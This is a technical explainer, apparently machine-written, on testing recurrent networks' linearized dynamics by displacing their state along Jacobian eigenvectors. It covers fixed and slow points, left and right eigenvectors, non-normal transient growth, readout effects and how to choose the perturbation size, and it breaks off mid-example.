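# Testing a recurrent network's linearized dynamics by displacing its state along Jacobian eigenvectors

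## The claim being tested and the concepts it uses

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of hidden activities, its *state*, from each step to the next. Anything it retains about earlier items is in that vector. To explain a trained network, researchers often look for states that the network's update leaves unchanged, and near each one they approximate the update with a linear model. This model is easy to solve, and it predicts whether a small displacement of the state will shrink, persist or grow, and how it will affect the network's output. Researchers can test these predictions by displacing the state of the actual network, running it forward, and comparing the results with the predictions.

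A recurrent network that sorts reviews into positive and negative holds a kind of running score in its state. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained such networks, including an LSTM (a common recurrent design with gates that control what it keeps), on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words. In the linear model of that LSTM, a displacement in the slowest direction takes roughly 1,000 words to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7), and a displacement in either of the next two directions takes roughly 100 words. These time constants give predictions that an experimenter can test by slightly nudging the real network's state and continuing the run. If the nudge comes after 88 words of a 175-word review, about 92% of it should remain at the end if it points in the slowest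 direction, and about 42% if it points in a 100-word direction. In a direction with a time constant of two words, less than 1% should remain after ten more words.

### The update and the points where it stands still

Write h(t) for the state and x(t) for the input at step t. The network's whole operation is then

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

where F stands for the trained update. Many networks in neuroscience run in continuous time instead, with dh/dt = G(h, x), so that G gives the velocity of the state. A simulation with a small time step Δt turns the second form into the first: F(h, x) = h + Δt·G(h, x).

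A *fixed point* h\* is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input is held constant at x\*: F(h\*, x\*) = h\*, or G(h\*, x\*) = 0 in continuous time. It depends on the input, so a different constant input can move or eliminate it. For the review network, the usual choice is zero input, which roughly corresponds to a string of words that carry no opinion.

Some fixed points are easy to find. An attractor draws in nearby states, so running the network until it settles is often enough, and running the dynamics backward leads to points that repel in every direction. Neither procedure finds a *saddle*, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds all of them. It minimizes a function related to the speed of the state,

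q(h) = ½|G(h, x)|²,

or, in discrete time, q(h) = ½|F(h, x) − h|², the form that the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives. The value of q is a single number, never negative, and zero only at a fixed point. A standard optimizer can therefore adjust h (the weights stay as training left them) until q stops falling. Because q can have many separate minima, Sussillo and Barak started the search many times, from states that the network had visited while it did its task.

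Sometimes the search comes to rest where q is small but above zero. The state still moves there, only slowly. Such a place is a *slow point*, and the motion left over per step, F(h, x) − h, is its *residual*. Sussillo and Barak show how one can arise in a system with two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁² − ¼ − a,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

When a is negative, the system has two fixed points. As a rises through zero, they merge and vanish, but q still has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where both variables change slowly, at a velocity of −a/2. Trajectories converge on a common path and slow down as they pass this "ghost" of a fixed point.

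A slow point may be all a network needs. Few realistic tasks call for infinite memory, and a state that barely drifts over 175 words is good enough for a review. It is harder to decide how slow a point must be. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted points with q below 10⁻⁸ (their q is divided by the number of units rather than by two). This gave them about 500 points, and other cutoffs produced similar results. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that such thresholds are subjective and that linear approximations do not hold around slow points. Sussillo and Barak, however, accept a slow point as long as the linear term outweighs both the residual and the curvature.

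### Jacobian, modes, line attractor and readout

Put the state a little way off a fixed point, at h\* + δ. The *Jacobian* J is the matrix of first derivatives of the update at h\*. Its entry Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ gives the change in unit i at the next step per small change in unit j now. If one ignores terms in δ² and beyond, the displacement obeys

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t),

and this is the *linearized model*. In most directions J turns a displacement as well as rescaling it. Along a *right eigenvector* r it only rescales, J r = λ r, and the number λ is the *eigenvalue*. A *kick*, meaning a small displacement added once, of size ε along r should thus measure ελ after one step and ελᵏ after k steps. An eigenvalue together with its eigenvectors makes up a *mode*. (A second set, the left eigenvectors, measures how much of each mode an arbitrary displacement contains; in a non-normal Jacobian they point in different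 directions from the right ones.)

The table uses four made-up eigenvalues to show the range of behaviour. The second column gives the equivalent continuous-time rate, ln λ per step, and the last two give the size of a displacement relative to its initial size.

| Eigenvalue λ | Rate per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.11 | 0.00001 | stable |
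| 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.99 | 0.95 | stable, nearly marginal |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | marginal |
| 1.1 | +0.095 | 2.6 | 117 | unstable |

In the linearized dynamics, a displacement along an eigenvector grows if the eigenvalue's magnitude is above 1 in discrete time, or if its real part is above zero in continuous time. Below these thresholds, the displacement shrinks. In discrete time, a negative eigenvalue also reverses the displacement's direction at every step. A complex pair of eigenvalues rotates the displacement in a plane.

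The figure of 117 is suspect because the linearized model has nothing to stop the growth. The tutorial *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020) illustrates the problem with the system dx/dt = sin x, which has an unstable fixed point at 0. A small displacement from that point grows by a factor of e per unit of time. For a state that starts at 0.01, the linear prediction after ten units is about 220. The true value is about 3.12, because the state has nearly reached the next fixed point, at π, which is stable.

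Marginal modes can store a quantity. If one eigenvalue is at or very near 1 and all the others are well inside the unit circle, a displacement along the first mode persists while displacements along the others decay. A *line attractor* is a curve of many such fixed or slow points that draws in nearby states, which can then rest almost anywhere along it. The 500 points in the Yelp LSTM lay close to one such curve. Words like "amazing" moved the state toward one end, words like "horrible" moved it toward the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. For tasks with N categories, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the corresponding object as a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

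The *readout* turns the state h into an answer. For a two-way classifier, it computes a score, w·h + b, with weights w and a constant b, and the sign of the score decides between positive and negative. In the Yelp LSTM, the curve of fixed points ran roughly parallel to w, so position along the curve was effectively the score.

### Three predictions

Every version of the test tracks the difference between a kicked run and a *control run*, in which the same network receives the same input without the kick.

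**Decay times.** A displacement along a stable mode should shrink to |λ| times its size at each step. Its time constant, the number of steps it needs to shrink by a factor of e, is −1/ln|λ|. This is about 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5 and about 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

On a line attractor, a kick along the line should move the state to a new resting place, so its difference from the control run should neither grow nor fade. If the eigenvalue is just below 1, the state should slowly return. If the line consists of slow points, the residual also moves the state along the line, and its speed can differ between the kicked and control runs, causing the difference between them to drift.

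Under the linearized model, displacing the state by δ should change the readout by w·δ immediately and by w·Jᵏδ after k steps. A displacement perpendicular to w should have no immediate effect on the readout, and little effect later if it also decays quickly. The model also implies that effects add, so a displacement cannot alter the effect of the next word. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports evidence against this in a later network trained on Yelp reviews. Words like "not" and "extremely" push that network's state off the line attractor, and until the state relaxes back, within 5 to 10 steps, the next word affects the output differently. An analyst who kept only the slow modes would therefore have missed how the network handles negation.

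### The first experiment: a three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak proposed a search for fixed points and also started their networks at displaced states, though they were asking a less specific question than the three predictions above.

Sussillo and Barak's main example is a 3-bit flip-flop. Three input lines carry brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times, and each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own line, ignoring the other two. The network must therefore distinguish eight memories. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on the task, drove it through all the transitions between memories, and minimized q starting from 600 of the states it visited. They left the input out of this search because the pulses were short and they were interested in the long-term behaviour. The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one per memory.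 Two had four unstable directions each, and the rest were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

Sussillo and Barak then started runs just off each saddle, along its unstable direction. The runs ended at attractors, which makes the saddles look like switching points between memories. Runs from the two points with four unstable directions appeared to connect three memory states, but Sussillo and Barak could not identify a use for these points.

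One experiment tested whether the network switches by way of a saddle by varying the input pulse for a single transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), in small increments from 0 to 1. A full pulse flips the bit. As intermediate pulses grew, the trajectories came closer to the saddle, until the state crossed to the new memory. This is good evidence that the saddle governs that transition, because the pulses displaced the state through the network's own input and the saddle's location came from a separate calculation.

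The flip-flop runs are weaker evidence for the linearized model's quantitative predictions. At a saddle, the model predicts that the state will move away along the unstable direction, one way or the other, and at what rate the displacement will grow. Where the run ends depends on the full network. Sussillo and Barak plotted where the runs went but did not compare their speed with the unstable eigenvalue. They also warned that a network that generates patterns may operate very far from any fixed point, so one cannot assume in advance that fixed points will explain it.

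### What a map of fixed points leaves open

Most later work mapped the linearized dynamics and inferred the network's mechanism from that map. But the eigenvalues come from derivatives at a single point. One can compute all of them without displacing the network, and they don't show how far from that point the linearization holds. A word or an input pulse moves the state by a distance learned in training, which may be too large for the linearization to apply.

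The usual justification for relying on the linearization is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, under which a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearization. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the neighbourhood, and it requires that no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. An ideal line attractor violates that condition at every point. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) acknowledges this gap and adds that it has not seemed to cause much trouble in practice.

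Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested their own linear model. Over a single step, using the nearest fixed point, its error was around 10% of the size of the state. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The linearized LSTM classified much less accurately than the original, but a linear model trained from scratch came within about 3 percentage points of the original, so the problem was the approximation rather than linearity itself. These results do not refute the predictions about kicks, because a kick experiment subtracts a control run, which may cancel some of the accumulated error. But a tidy spectrum does not guarantee that the linear model stays accurate over the length of a review.

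A second reason for doubt is that networks can solve the same task with different arrangements of fixed points. Smith and colleagues trained a 100-unit network on a three-bit memory task and found the usual layout of stable points at the corners and saddles between them. When they trained the network jointly with a linear companion model, it solved the task with eight marginally stable points instead, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and the linear approximation fitted much better. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that sustain discrete memories without any fixed-point attractors. So a layout that makes sense for the task is weak evidence that a given network relies on it.

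Large displacements raise a separate problem because the fixed points alone do not show where the boundaries between basins of attraction lie. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) studied a 3-unit network that stores two bits. Pushing the network's state toward the target attractor did not get it there, but a push of the same size aimed across the boundary between the two basins did. Barak, who helped devise the original method, now states this limitation explicitly.

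Comparing a network's measured response with the predicted one settles the matter for that network, and such comparisons have begun to appear. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier whose fixed point shifts at every tick, so the task itself keeps displacing the state from its target. Across 1,536 image-tick pairs, the median displacement shrank to 0.11 of its size in one step, close to the 0.14 predicted from the largest eigenvalue. But a single step of such rapid decay gives little information about slow modes, and the displacement was not confined to one mode. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) reports a more direct test, which changed the amount of one chosen mode once and then let the unmodified network run.

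## Working out what the linearized model predicts

A kick experiment tests the linearized model only if someone has worked out the prediction before the run. Call the control run h(t) and the kicked run h(t) + δ(t). One step later they differ by F(h + δ, x) − F(h, x), which to first order is Jδ. The subtraction cancels any motion that the two runs share, including the residual at a slow point. If J stays the same from step to step, then t steps after a kick δ the difference is

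δ(t) = Jᵗ δ.

J changes if the state moves far. *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (2026) shows that displacements can keep growing under a sequence of changing Jacobians even when all the eigenvalues of each Jacobian lie inside the unit circle. The prediction for a moving state therefore uses the product of the Jacobians along the control run. The formulas below assume that the state stays close enough to one fixed or slow point that a single J is adequate.

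### From the Jacobian to a sum of modes

If J has a full set of eigenvectors, it factors as J = RΛL. The columns of R are the right eigenvectors rₐ, Λ holds the eigenvalues λₐ on its diagonal, and L is the inverse of R. The rows of L are the left eigenvectors lₐ. In the product J² = RΛLRΛL the inner LR cancels, which leaves RΛ²L, and in the same way Jᵗ = RΛᵗL. Written out mode by mode:

δ(t) = Σₐ λₐᵗ rₐ (lₐ·δ).

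The dot product lₐ·δ is the amount of mode a in the displacement δ, λₐᵗ scales that amount, and rₐ is the direction in which it appears. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this sum to track the effects of single words, taking δ to be the change that a word makes to the state.

Because LR is the identity, each left eigenvector has a dot product of 1 with its own right eigenvector and 0 with all the others. Numerical software usually returns both kinds at unit length, so the analyst has to divide each l by l·r before using the formula. *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* (Greenbaum, Li and Overton, 2019) notes that this division is always possible for an eigenvalue that occurs only once, because its left and right eigenvectors cannot be perpendicular.

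A network with two units is enough to show most of what can happen. Let its Jacobian be

J = [[0.99, 0.5], [0, 0.5]].

At each step, unit 1's displacement becomes 99% of its previous value plus half of unit 2's previous displacement. Unit 2's displacement halves at each step and is unaffected by unit 1's.

| | Slow mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue λ | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Right eigenvector r | (1, 0) | (1, −0.98) |
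| Left eigenvector l | (1, 1.02) | (0, −1.02) |
| Time constant in steps | 99.5 | 1.44 |

A displacement along (1, −0.98) contains essentially none of the slow mode, because 1 − 1.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0. It halves at every step, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten steps.

A kick along (0, 1) excites the slow mode even though it is perpendicular to the slow right eigenvector, because its dot product with the slow *left* eigenvector is 1.02. The kick contains 1.02 of the slow mode and −1.02 of the fast one. Their contributions to unit 1 cancel at first. The fast one then decays, leaving a displacement of 1.02 × 0.99ᵗ along (1, 0). The displacement therefore moves from unit 2 to unit 1 over the first few steps, then decays slowly there.

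### Time constants and the size of a time step

Setting |λ|ᵗ equal to e^(−t/τ) and taking logarithms gives the time constant, τ = 1/|ln|λ||. For a growing mode, τ is the time in which the displacement grows by a factor of e. A decaying displacement takes τ·ln 100, or about 4.6 time constants, to fall to 1% of its initial size, which is 458 steps for the slow mode in the example and 7 for the fast one.

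When λ is close to 1, a small error in λ produces a large error in the time constant. If the computed eigenvalue is 0.999 and the true value lies anywhere between 0.9985 and 0.9995, the time constant lies anywhere between 666 and 2,000 steps. The fraction of the displacement left after 20 steps is much better determined, at 97% to 99%. For very slow modes, it is safer to predict λᵗ over the length of the planned run and compare that with the measured decay.

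In continuous time the linearized model is dδ/dt = Aδ, where A is the Jacobian of the velocity G. A displacement along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ evolves as e^(μt), so its size follows e^(Re(μ)t) and a decaying mode has

τ = −1/Re(μ).

Slow modes therefore have eigenvalues near 0 in continuous time and near 1 in discrete time. A simulation that updates the state from h to h + Δt·G(h) has the Jacobian J = I + Δt·A. J has the same eigenvectors as A, and each eigenvalue μ of A becomes λ = 1 + μΔt in J. The conversion also works in reverse. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) estimates the continuous-time Jacobian of a trained network by running the network for a single step from a fixed point.

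The two time constants agree only if the step is short compared with the decay. Suppose the example came from a continuous system simulated at Δt = 1 ms. Its eigenvalues would be μ = −0.01 and −0.5 per millisecond, with time constants of 100 ms and 2 ms. In the simulated network, the time constants are 99.5 and 1.44 steps. The slow mode is almost unaffected, but the fast one decays in about 28% less time than the continuous formula predicts. For an oscillating mode, the formula can predict decay when the simulated activity grows. A mode with μ = −0.001 ± 0.1i per millisecond decays with a time constant of 1,000 ms in the continuous system, but at the same step size |1 + μΔt| is 1.004, so the simulated oscillation grows. Predictions for the simulated network should therefore use the Jacobian of the update that the computer actually runs.

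The same caution applies to networks that mix the old state with a newly computed one, F(h) = (1 − β)h + βf(h). Mixing doesn't move the fixed points, but it changes each eigenvalue λ of f's Jacobian to 1 − β + βλ. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) uses this rule for looped reasoners, networks that refine an answer by applying one block to it repeatedly. On one Sudoku puzzle, the dominant eigenvalue pair near the halting point of such a model was −0.13 ± 1.03i, with magnitude 1.04. If those are eigenvalues of the unmixed map, β = 0.5 changes them to about 0.44 ± 0.52i, with magnitude 0.67. This makes the mode stable and lengthens its period from 3.7 steps to 7.2.

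This shortcut does not work for every network. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained networks in which every unit learns its own leak rate, which corresponds to β. Computing the Jacobian then requires differentiating the whole update.

### Pairs of complex eigenvalues

A real Jacobian can have complex eigenvalues only in conjugate pairs, λ = |λ|e^(±iω). The eigenvectors are complex too, and nobody can add a complex vector to a real state. The kick goes into the plane that the eigenvector's real and imaginary parts span. Write r = a + ib. Comparing the real and imaginary parts of J r = λ r shows that a kick of εa becomes

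δ(t) = ε|λ|ᵗ (a cos ωt − b sin ωt).

The displacement rotates within the plane and decays with envelope |λ|ᵗ. Each rotation takes 2π/ω steps, so the frequency in hertz is ω/(2π) times the number of steps per second.

If a and b differ in length or are not perpendicular, the path is a flattened spiral, and the size of δ(t) oscillates around the exponential envelope. A plain exponential can then fit that size poorly even if the network is perfectly linear. The complex number l·δ(t) avoids this problem because at each step its magnitude is multiplied by exactly |λ| and its angle advances by ω. (Some libraries return the complex conjugate of l, which reverses the apparent rotation.) The response that an oscillating mode induces in the rest of the network can almost vanish at one step, but not at two successive steps, so in their proofs Park and Rusch instead bound its combined size over two steps.

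The linearized model also predicts the frequency of oscillation. In one of Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks, which ran at 1,000 steps per second, two fixed points had unstable eigenvalue pairs with predicted frequencies of 27.7 and 34.4 Hz. When they let the network run freely from nearby states, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz. The predictions were 4% and 7.5% too high, which is close considering that these modes had grown into sustained oscillations, beyond the range where the linearized model strictly applies.

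### Kicking along one eigenvector and measuring with the other

The test displaces the state along a right eigenvector r of the Jacobian J because J r = λ r, so a displacement along r stays along r and excites no other mode. It then measures the displacement δ by taking its dot product with the left eigenvector l for the same eigenvalue, because l·(Jδ) = λ(l·δ) for every δ. As a result, l·δ(t) is proportional to λᵗ even if the initial displacement was slightly off and included other modes.

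Ordinary projection onto r does not have this property. In the example, the fast kick (1, −0.98) has a dot product of 1 with the slow right eigenvector (1, 0), so this measurement would show a full unit of slow displacement that disappears within a few steps. The kick's dot product with the slow left eigenvector is zero from the start.

Swapping the roles also makes the kick unsuitable for isolating one decay rate. After one step, a unit kick along the slow *left* eigenvector, (0.70, 0.71) at unit length, still measures 0.99 in that direction, but the state has also moved 0.5 at right angles to it. Park and Rusch used this effect to learn how strongly an oscillation drives the rest of the state. They changed the amount of the oscillating mode along a left basis and predicted the sideways response with the full matrix power of J.

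How accurately the kick has to point depends on the angle between a mode's left and right eigenvectors, l and r. Greenbaum and colleagues give the standard measure, |l||r| with l·r = 1, which equals 1 divided by the cosine of that angle. It is 1.43 in the example. If it were 100, a 1% error in the direction of a fast kick could excite the slow mode as much as a deliberate kick of the same size along the slow eigenvector.

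Finding the eigenvectors of J takes a lot of computation for large networks but is feasible. Li (2026), in *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, used Arnoldi iteration to obtain the leading eigenvalues of a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters without writing out J. Arnoldi iteration needs only products of J with chosen vectors, which automatic differentiation supplies. Running it on the transpose of J yields the left eigenvectors.

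### The decay of one mode and the full linear response

The linearized model predicts that any displacement δ becomes Jᵗδ after t steps. This is easy to confuse with the prediction that a displacement of size ε along a right eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has size ε|λ|ᵗ after t steps. The two agree for a displacement along a single real eigenvector but differ for most others.

The left and right eigenvectors of J are the same if J is *normal*, meaning that JJᵀ = JᵀJ. The eigenvectors are then also mutually perpendicular, or can be chosen to be if some eigenvalues coincide. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) explains that the right eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not all perpendicular to each other. Modes can therefore partly cancel in the initial displacement. As the faster-decaying mode shrinks, it cancels less of the other, and the displacement grows. This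 *transient growth* can happen even when every eigenvalue is well inside the unit circle.

The table follows four kicks of unit length in the example and gives the size of Jᵗδ.

| Steps after kick | Along slow right eigenvector | Along fast right eigenvector | Along (0, 1) | Along slow left eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
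| 5 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 0.61 | below 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Only kicks along the two right eigenvectors decay as pure exponentials. The kick along (0, 1) shrinks by 29%, regains most of that loss, and then decays at the slow rate. The linearized model predicts this entire curve, although no single eigenvalue describes it.

The largest singular value of J is the largest factor by which one step can lengthen a displacement, so displacements can grow only if it exceeds 1. Here it is 1.14, and some displacements are still longer after 35 steps than they were at the start. In continuous time, growth is possible if the symmetric part of the Jacobian, ½(A + Aᵀ), has a positive eigenvalue. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) uses the symmetric part of the connection matrix in this way. *Non-normal spectral signatures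 of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives a more extreme two-variable example from an optimizer with momentum. Its eigenvalues have magnitudes of at most 0.949, but a single step can multiply a displacement by 5.1, and displacements can exceed their initial size for about 30 steps.

The 0.5 in the top right corner of the matrix causes this behaviour. If it were zero, the eigenvalues and time constants would be the same, but the kick along (0, 1) would vanish within a few steps. The Schur decomposition puts any matrix into a triangular form like this one, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and one-way couplings between perpendicular directions off it. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) uses it to distinguish activity that is large because it decays slowly from activity that is large because of transient growth. *Non-normal Recurrent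 Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) describes a normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues as equivalent in the long term, which is true of the rate of decay but not always of the amount that remains. Here, after the first few steps, the matrix with the 0.5 keeps 1.02 × 0.99ᵗ of the kick, while the matrix with zero in its place keeps almost none.

A short time step can hide this non-normality. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) points out that I + Δt·A is normal to first order in Δt, however non-normal A may be. This limits the effect of non-normality in one step, but the effect can build up over the many steps of a run. With Δt = 0.01, the example's Jacobian becomes [[0.9999, 0.005], [0, 0.995]], which looks almost normal. Its eigenvectors are unchanged, so a kick along (0, 1) still contains 1.02 of the slow mode.

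### What reaches the output

For a kick of size ε along one real right eigenvector, the change in the score, w·δ(t), is

ε λᵗ (w·r),

and for an arbitrary kick it is the sum of λₐᵗ (w·rₐ)(lₐ·δ) over all modes. So a mode affects the score only if the kick contains some of it and the readout also picks up its direction. If the recorded output is a probability, a small change in the score has to be multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A kick can therefore seem to do nothing merely because the classifier was already certain.

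A kick perpendicular to w does not change the score at first but can change it later. Suppose the readout in the example uses only unit 1, so w = (1, 0). A unit kick along (0, 1) changes the score by 0.5 after one step and by 0.94 after six, and the change then fades with the slow time constant. In an LSTM whose readout uses only the hidden vector, the architecture imposes a similar delay, because a kick to the cell vector cannot affect the score until the next step.

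If the eigenvalues are distinct, a kick stays invisible permanently only if every mode it contains has w·r = 0. With w = (0.98, 1), a kick along the fast right eigenvector never changes the score. With w = (0, 1), a kick along the slow one never does, even though the state stays displaced for hundreds of steps. Being invisible at one instant is a much weaker property, and Park and Rusch make the same distinction in designing their own network. The network's symmetry creates directions in state space that the readout ignores and that, by construction, cannot affect the rest of the state.

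Output and state can thus settle at very different speeds. *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives an extreme case, in networks that start out random and learn to hold several output values. At the edge of chaos, the internal state takes ever longer to settle after a perturbation, while the settling time of the output remains finite. Oscillating modes can also be hidden from the output. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks, the output is the plain average over all units, so units that oscillate out of phase cancel. A complex mode stays invisible in the output at all times only if w is perpendicular to both a and b.

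### Eigenvalues that nearly coincide

All of these predictions require meaningful eigenvectors, but the eigenvectors may not be meaningful when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because a small change in J can then rotate them a lot. For example, the Jacobians [[0.990, 0], [0, 0.989]] and [[0.990, 0.001], [0, 0.989]] have the same eigenvalues, but the second right eigenvector is (0, 1) for the first matrix and (1, −1) for the second. Changing one entry by 0.001 rotates this eigenvector by 45 degrees. Linearizing at a slightly different point on a line attractor can easily change J by that much.

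Greenbaum and colleagues explain this with a bound on how far an eigenvector moves. The bound is the size of the change in the matrix divided by the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue, times a factor that grows as the eigenvectors become more skewed. If two eigenvalues are equal, they may have only one eigenvector between them. In that case the expansion in modes fails, and terms like tλᵗ⁻¹ appear in the response. A feedforward chain, in which each unit drives only the next, is the extreme case. The full prediction Jᵗδ remains valid in all these cases.

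The plane that the two eigenvectors span is usually much better determined than either of them. The users' guide to LAPACK, a standard matrix library, gives separate error bounds for single eigenvectors and for the shared subspace of a cluster, and names the routines that report each. An analyst can compare the bounds and, if the single eigenvectors are unreliable, displace the state in any direction within the subspace. J maps the subspace into itself, so the linearized model predicts that the displacement will stay there and gives its path. In the Jacobians above, the time constants are 99.5 and 90.4 steps. The analyst can test whether a displacement in this plane lasts about that long, but should not attach either number to a particular direction.

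Slow modes are especially likely to crowd together in gated networks. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2021) analyses large networks with random weights and a gate that controls how fast each unit changes. As this gate becomes more like a switch, eigenvalues gather near zero, the slow end of the spectrum in continuous time. The Yelp LSTM's two modes that last roughly 100 words may be a small cluster of this kind. Unless their eigenvalues differ by much more than the uncertainty in J, an experimenter should test the plane they span, not each eigenvector separately.

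## Choosing the size of the displacement

The linearized model is exact only for an infinitely small displacement, but an experimenter has to pick a finite one. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), which linearizes trained networks around slow points, states the approximation for "sufficiently small perturbations". This is the usual condition, but it gives no number and sets no lower limit, which is needed because a displacement at a slow point can also be too small.

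### Upper and lower limits around a slow point

Write ρ = F(h\*, x\*) − h\* for the residual at a slow point h\*, and H for the second derivatives of the update. A state displaced by δ then moves in one step by

F(h\* + δ) − (h\* + δ) = ρ + (J − I)δ + ½δᵀHδ + …

Sussillo and Barak accept a linear description where the middle term outweighs each of its neighbours:

|(J − I)δ| > |ρ|  and  |(J − I)δ| > ½|δᵀHδ|.

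In continuous time, the Jacobian of the velocity takes the place of J − I. As δ grows, the residual stays the same, the linear term grows in proportion to δ, and the quadratic term grows with δ². A displacement that is too small therefore violates the left inequality, and one that is too large violates the right. The usable displacements form a ring around the slow point, or a filled disc if it is an exact fixed point, where ρ is zero.

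The ring has a different width in each direction. Take a kick of size s along a right eigenvector whose eigenvalue λ is real and slightly below 1. The linear term is (1 − λ)s, which is close to s/τ. If κ is the curvature in that direction, the quadratic term is ½κs². Substituting these into the two inequalities gives

τ|ρ| < s < 2/(κτ).

As the time constant τ increases, the lower limit on the displacement rises and the upper limit falls. A displacement can satisfy both limits only if κτ²|ρ| is below 2, so a mode that decays ten times more slowly needs a point where the residual |ρ| is a hundred times smaller. The slowest direction usually matters most because it holds the network's memory, but it has the narrowest range of usable displacements.

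The table shows this for a residual of 0.001 per step and an assumed curvature of 0.1.

| Time constant in steps | Lower limit | Upper limit | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 2 | a factor of 200 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | a factor of 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 | none |

A residual of 0.001 is realistic. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a cutoff of q below 10⁻⁸, with q averaged over the units, which lets |ρ| reach 0.001 in a network of 100 units. With τ = 1,000 the lower limit is then 1, so a displacement spread evenly over the network would have to move every unit by more than 0.1, which is large if activities run from −1 to 1. Under Sussillo and Barak's definition, q = ½|ρ|², the same cutoff would allow a residual of only 0.00014 and a lower limit of 0.14, so a reported tolerance is hard to interpret without its formula. The search would have to bring |ρ| below 0.00002, or the per-unit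 q below 4 × 10⁻¹², to leave any usable range of displacement sizes for the 1,000-step mode in the table.

Sussillo and Barak report that the constant term was negligible in practice. In their network for averaging the last two input pulses, they started long simulations from slow points with q up to 10⁻⁷, where the speed is at most about 0.00045 per second. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, and a state moving at that speed would drift 0.013 in that time. They also mapped points with q up to 10⁻⁴, where the drift over the same time could reach 0.4. Whether the constant term is negligible therefore depends on the length of the run as well as the cutoff on q.

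At the upper limit, s = 2/(κτ), the quadratic term is as large as the linear one, so the first step can show twice the predicted decay or none. For a decay rate within about 10% of the prediction, the displacement should be no more than a tenth of this limit, which requires an estimate of κ. A lemma in *Refresh or Realize?* (2026) bounds the remainder of any smooth vector-valued map by ½L|δ|², where L is the greatest rate at which its Jacobian changes as the state moves. Because L is a maximum over all directions, it can be much larger than κ for a particular mode. Comparing the Jacobian at h\* with the Jacobian a short distance s along r takes less computation. The size of (J(h\* + sr) − J(h\*))r, divided by s, approximates κ.

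### What a control run removes

The lower limit on the displacement, τ|ρ|, applies when a linear model has to describe the state's whole motion. If the experiment instead subtracts a control run that has no displacement, the residual ρ cancels, so the displacement can be much smaller than τ|ρ|.

The residual still matters because it moves both runs away from the point where the analyst computed J. Over one time constant, the control run moves by up to about τ|ρ|, which changes the eigenvalue by about κτ|ρ|. The measured decay rate is only 1/τ per step, so the relative error in the rate is about κτ²|ρ|. The same quantity determined whether the ring existed, but here it gives an error that does not depend on the size of the kick.

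Suppose the time constant τ is 1,000 steps, the curvature κ has magnitude 0.1, and the residual along the slow direction is 0.001. After 20 steps, the control run has moved 0.02, and the eigenvalue has changed from 0.999 to either 0.997 or 1.001, depending on the sign of the curvature. Over those 20 steps, an infinitesimal displacement would decay as if its time constant were about 510 steps in the first case and 20,000 in the second. The remedies are to find a slower point, shorten the run, or predict with the product of the Jacobians along the control run.

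At a local minimum of q where the velocity isn't zero, the residual always has a component along the slowest mode, so it cannot point only along fast directions, where it would soon die out. The gradient of q is Aᵀ times the velocity, where A is the Jacobian of the velocity. Because the gradient is zero at the minimum, the velocity is a left eigenvector of A with eigenvalue zero. Sussillo and Barak expect most local minima in recurrent networks to be of this kind. Along the slowest mode, as at the ghost of a fixed point, the linear term is zero, so no displacement size satisfies their left inequality.

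### A ladder of sizes

In practice the analyst rarely knows κ well, and the safest course is to repeat the kick at several sizes. One unit is enough to show what to expect. Let

h(t+1) = tanh(0.95 h(t)),

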